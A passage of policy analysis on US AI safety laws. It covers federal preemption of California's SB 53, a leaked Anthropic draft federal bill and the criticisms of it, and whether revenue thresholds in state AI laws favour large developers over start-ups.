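SB 53 doesn't apply where Congress or a court decides that federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An agreement with the Pentagon could therefore release a developer from some of the law's duties. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't cancel those laws by itself, but it gave companies a reason to doubt how long the laws would last.

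A federal law could improve on the state laws. It would end differences between them, such as California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines for reporting an incident, and it could impose larger penalties. Its effect on companies' safety would depend on what replaced the state duties. If Congress overrode those duties without creating equivalent ones, developers would again have to rely mainly on voluntary promises and EU rules.

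In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory federal testing programme for advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model outside it. A daily fine addresses a weakness of the state laws, because the total grows for as long as a company gains from breaking the rule.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. They objected to three features:

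- **Evaluators wouldn't need a licence.** A company might choose a lenient one. Illinois doesn't license its auditors either, but it does require them to be independent and competent.
- **The government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model.** That is hard to do when the developer has most of the evidence. A demanding test would, however, make it harder for officials to block a company for political reasons, which Anthropic had cause to worry about after its dispute with the Pentagon.
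- **The bill would override some state laws.** Anthropic said the wording wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

The draft is awkward for Anthropic because its reasons for dropping its promise to pause imply that it should want a law that firmly binds its rivals. Anthropic may have judged that Congress would pass only a modest bill, but critics could reasonably ask why it didn't propose a stronger one first.

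### Do the laws favour large companies?

Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose lawyers, documents and audits cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, but less than 0.01% for one with revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. An established developer could therefore support a disclosure law partly because it would hurt newcomers more.

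The state laws address this objection by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models still have to publish basic facts about them and report critical incidents, but only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules. The EU code also lets small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed model reports. On this evidence, the rules burden the leading developers more than their smaller competitors.

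The objection is stronger for companies just above the revenue limit. They would suddenly have to pay for an audit in Illinois and explain how they follow "industry-consensus best practices", which their largest rivals will have done much to define. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

Exempting small companies also creates a safety gap, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. Such a company could train a highly capable model without having to publish a safety framework. New York originally defined large developers by their computing costs, which would have covered such a company sooner, but it later adopted California's revenue test. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend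 each year whether to change the state's definitions.
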